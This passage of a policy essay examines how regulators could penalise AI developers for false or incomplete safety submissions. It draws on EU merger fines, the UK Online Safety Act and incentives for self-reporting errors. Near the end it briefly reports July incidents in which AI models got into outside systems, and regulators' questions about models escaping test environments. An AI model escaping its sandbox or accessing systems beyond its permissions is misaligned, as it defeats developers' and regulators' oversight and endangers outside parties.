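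EU merger law achieves a similar effect with a separate penalty. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until it gives complete and correct answers to a formal request. For the developer in the example, that would be up to about $8 million a day. An AI regulator could use such a penalty as soon as it had identified the missing information, without first proving who was at fault.

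### Refusing to process and withdrawing approval

A regulator that can delay a launch may not need to fine the developer. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the developer's $60 billion annual turnover, each day of delay would postpone about $16 million in sales, and a 30-day delay would postpone nearly $500 million. The developer would lose less than this because some customers would wait or use an older model. But the loss could easily exceed the $50 million the developer hoped to gain, and it would come immediately.

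GE experienced a mild version of this. After the Commission warned it of a possible investigation, GE withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one 11 days later, which restarted the review. A similar restart would suit the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act.

Withdrawing approval is much harder. The European Commission can revoke a merger clearance that was based on incorrect information. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* reports that it has done so only once on these grounds, for the drug companies Sanofi and Synthélabo in 1999, and that it later approved that merger with conditions.

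A current case shows the difficulty. In 2024 the investment firm KKR bought NetCo, an Italian broadband network. Loyens & Loeff's *Commission Sends Statement Of Objections To KKR Over Incorrect Information* (2026) explains that the Commission approved the deal after KKR assured it that NetCo's contracts with other operators would stay in place and change only by mutual agreement. Those operators later complained that NetCo had raised their prices unilaterally. In autumn 2026 the Commission formally accused KKR of supplying incorrect or misleading information, at least negligently. KKR stands by its statements and points out that its approval remains valid. Revoking the approval would only reopen the review, and the Commission could break up the deal only if the new review went against KKR.

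Sigma-Aldrich also kept much of what it had gained. The European Commission concluded that if it had known about the iCap project, it would have required the company to transfer it to the buyer, Honeywell. Instead, Sigma-Aldrich and Merck kept the right to use iCap, and Honeywell got only a non-exclusive licence 16 months after the approval. A regulator that can't undo a decision should at least be able to take away what the company gained from it.

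For an AI model already in use, a narrower order would often be better than a recall. If a developer hid the result of a cyberattack test, the regulator could require the developer to restrict the model's use for hacking until an outside tester had repeated the test. Ordinary customers could keep using the model as before. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which Martino Lena lists among the Commission's new enforcement powers, allows the Commission to request corrective measures of this general kind.

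### Making a manager answer

A company pays its fines with its shareholders' money, while a manager who hid a bad result may have received a bonus for launching on time. Personal liability is meant to penalize that manager directly.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media and search services, has well-designed accuracy rules. When the regulator, Ofcom, formally demands information, the company must ensure that its answer is accurate in all material respects. A company commits a crime if it knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is false in a material respect. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies. If the company commits the crime, the named manager does too, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

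Prosecutors must therefore prove that the company was dishonest or reckless, but not that the manager was. Suppose a vice-president at an AI developer orders staff to delete the tenth test from an answer to a regulator. Under a similar rule, the named manager could be guilty without knowing about the order, if they had never set up a way for test results to reach them. If a compliance manager instead forgot to look for the tenth test, the false answer might be neither knowing nor reckless, and nobody would go to prison. The company could still face a civil penalty, which under the Online Safety Act can reach the higher of £18 million and 10% of worldwide revenue.

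A company might name someone junior who can take the blame. Ofcom's rule reduces this risk by requiring the named manager to be in a position to ensure compliance. A safety law could go further and require the company to name whoever can delay the launch.

Personal liability may also make people reluctant to supervise a developer's reports. Or it may make them insist on more staff and better records first, which would be useful. But liability should remain limited to dishonest or reckless answers. AI developers need experienced supervisors, and few would volunteer if an engineer's coding error could send them to prison.

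A signature alone doesn't make the signatory personally liable. GE's representative declared that the company's merger notification was true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge, but the Commission fined only GE.

### Why correcting an error has to be cheap

Large fines can discourage developers from reporting their own errors, which is the behaviour a regulator most wants. Suppose a developer discovers that a software fault dropped its tenth test from a report, and nobody outside knows. If the fine is $250 million and there is a 20% chance that someone will find out, reporting the error costs the developer $250 million for certain, while saying nothing costs $50 million on average.

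A modest discount doesn't solve this. In 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield and its former parent about €172,000 in total, after a 30% reduction for cooperating, because Eurofield had answered questions about the artificial turf market incompletely. Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025) explains that investigators found the omissions by comparing Eurofield's first reply with documents from unannounced inspections. The companies then admitted liability and supplied the missing documents, along with others that the Commission hadn't known were missing.

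A 30% discount may be a fair reward for a company that has already been caught. For the AI developer that hasn't been caught, it would reduce the cost of reporting to $175 million, still more than three times the expected cost of silence. The discount would have to exceed 80% for reporting to cost less than silence. In general, it has to exceed one minus the chance of detection.

Regulators can also increase the penalty for silence. If staying silent about an honest error counted as deliberate concealment and tripled the fine, the expected cost of silence would rise to $150 million. A discount of just over 40% would then be enough.

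The Commission gives companies little encouragement of this kind. In GE's case it gave no credit for the apology or the quick refiling. That was reasonable, because GE corrected its notification only after a customer had contradicted it and the Commission had raised the possibility of an investigation. But the Commission also reasoned that accepting responsibility could not undo a breach that was complete on the day of filing. A company that discovered its own mistake a day later might conclude it had nothing to gain by reporting it.

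The Commission gave Facebook credit for cooperating with the penalty proceedings. Facebook admitted the breach and gave up its rights to see the Commission's file and have an oral hearing. This saved officials time but did not get them correct information any sooner.

A British case is closer to the problem AI developers will face. Fenix, the company that runs OnlyFans, told Ofcom that its age-checking software sent users for further checks if they appeared to be under 23, but the setting was actually 20. The software's supplier pointed out the discrepancy in January 2024, and Fenix told Ofcom that month. In March 2025 Ofcom fined it £1.05 million under older rules for video services, after a 30% reduction for settling the case. Some penalty was defensible, because the wrong figure had stood for well over a year and Fenix could have checked it. But another company in the same position might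 notice that Fenix would probably have paid nothing if it had changed the setting without telling Ofcom.

For AI submissions, a sensible rule would impose no penalty for an honest error if the developer warns the regulator within five business days of the first credible sign of it and before an official asks. This is slightly more lenient than the nuclear regulator's approach, because the developer would qualify even if an official had already relied on the information. A careless error could receive a much smaller penalty on the same terms.

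Even after credit for confessing, the fine for a deliberate lie should be at least the developer's whole gain plus a further penalty. Otherwise the developer in the example could hide its result, launch the model, collect the $50 million, and then confess and keep some of the money.

### Who should bring the case

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' summaries, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties can't sue over a breach of the reporting rules, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

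A judge with no connection to the original inquiry is a valuable safeguard when a company may owe millions. But the attorney general's lawyers have many other cases and are unlikely to start one over the omission of three ambiguous test results. The emergency office would notice the omission first but could do little about it.

The European Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the fine, and the company can then appeal to the EU's courts. GE objected that the officials it was accused of misleading had also worked on the case against it. The Commission replied that keeping the same team preserved its knowledge of the case, and that the commissioners took the final decision. That answer is reasonable for a €52 million fine with a right of appeal, but a regulator would be wiser to bring in officials who hadn't received the original submission when it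 accuses someone of lying on purpose.

The process has been slow even with one body in every role. Kingspan notified its merger in March 2021. The Commission opened its investigation into misleading information in November 2022, sent formal charges in March 2024 and imposed the fine in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger*. Macfarlanes' *Kingspan Fine And KKR Statement Of Objections Reveal Commission's Firm Stance* (2026) reports that the Commission dropped two of its original six charges during the case. On that timetable, a regulator might fine an AI developer for a false report several model generations after people had stopped using the model it covered.

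The best arrangement would probably divide cases by seriousness. The office that receives submissions should be able to demand corrections, issue citations and impose small penalties, subject to appeal. An attorney general or equivalent prosecutor should take deliberate concealment to court, where the maximum fine should be a share of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters because some AI developers raise billions from investors before they sell much. A developer with $100 million in sales would owe at most $3 million under a pure 3% rule, so the AI Act's alternative maximum of €15 million would be much more useful against it.

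Private lawsuits are a poor way to police confidential submissions, since plaintiffs usually can't read them. Lawsuits would also give developers another reason to write defensively. Outsiders can help more by reporting contradictions, as GE's customer did, so a regulator should have a simple way to receive complaints and should answer them.

### Enforcement against AI developers so far

By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have fined a frontier AI developer for a false or incomplete safety submission, though several had begun asking questions.

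In August, soon after its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission's AI Office reportedly sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, the requests cover how the companies test for cybersecurity risks, what stops their models from taking unauthorised actions, and what happens when a model escapes its test environment. The requests followed the July incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into outside systems.

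These requests could lead to the first penalties under the AI Act for misleading answers. If the Commission made them under Article 91, a developer that negligently left a known escape out of its reply would risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover. The Commission's competition officials have also become stricter. Macfarlanes notes that the Kingspan fine marked the first finding of this kind in more than five years, and the charges against KKR followed within weeks.

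An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC's consumer protection powers are better suited to misleading public claims than to confidential reports.

California's attorney general has gone furthest with his November suit against OpenAI, which seeks civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law rather than SB 53, its frontier AI law. If the court counts violations as broadly as in the Johnson & Johnson case, OpenAI could owe far more than SB 53's $1 million maximum for a false statement.
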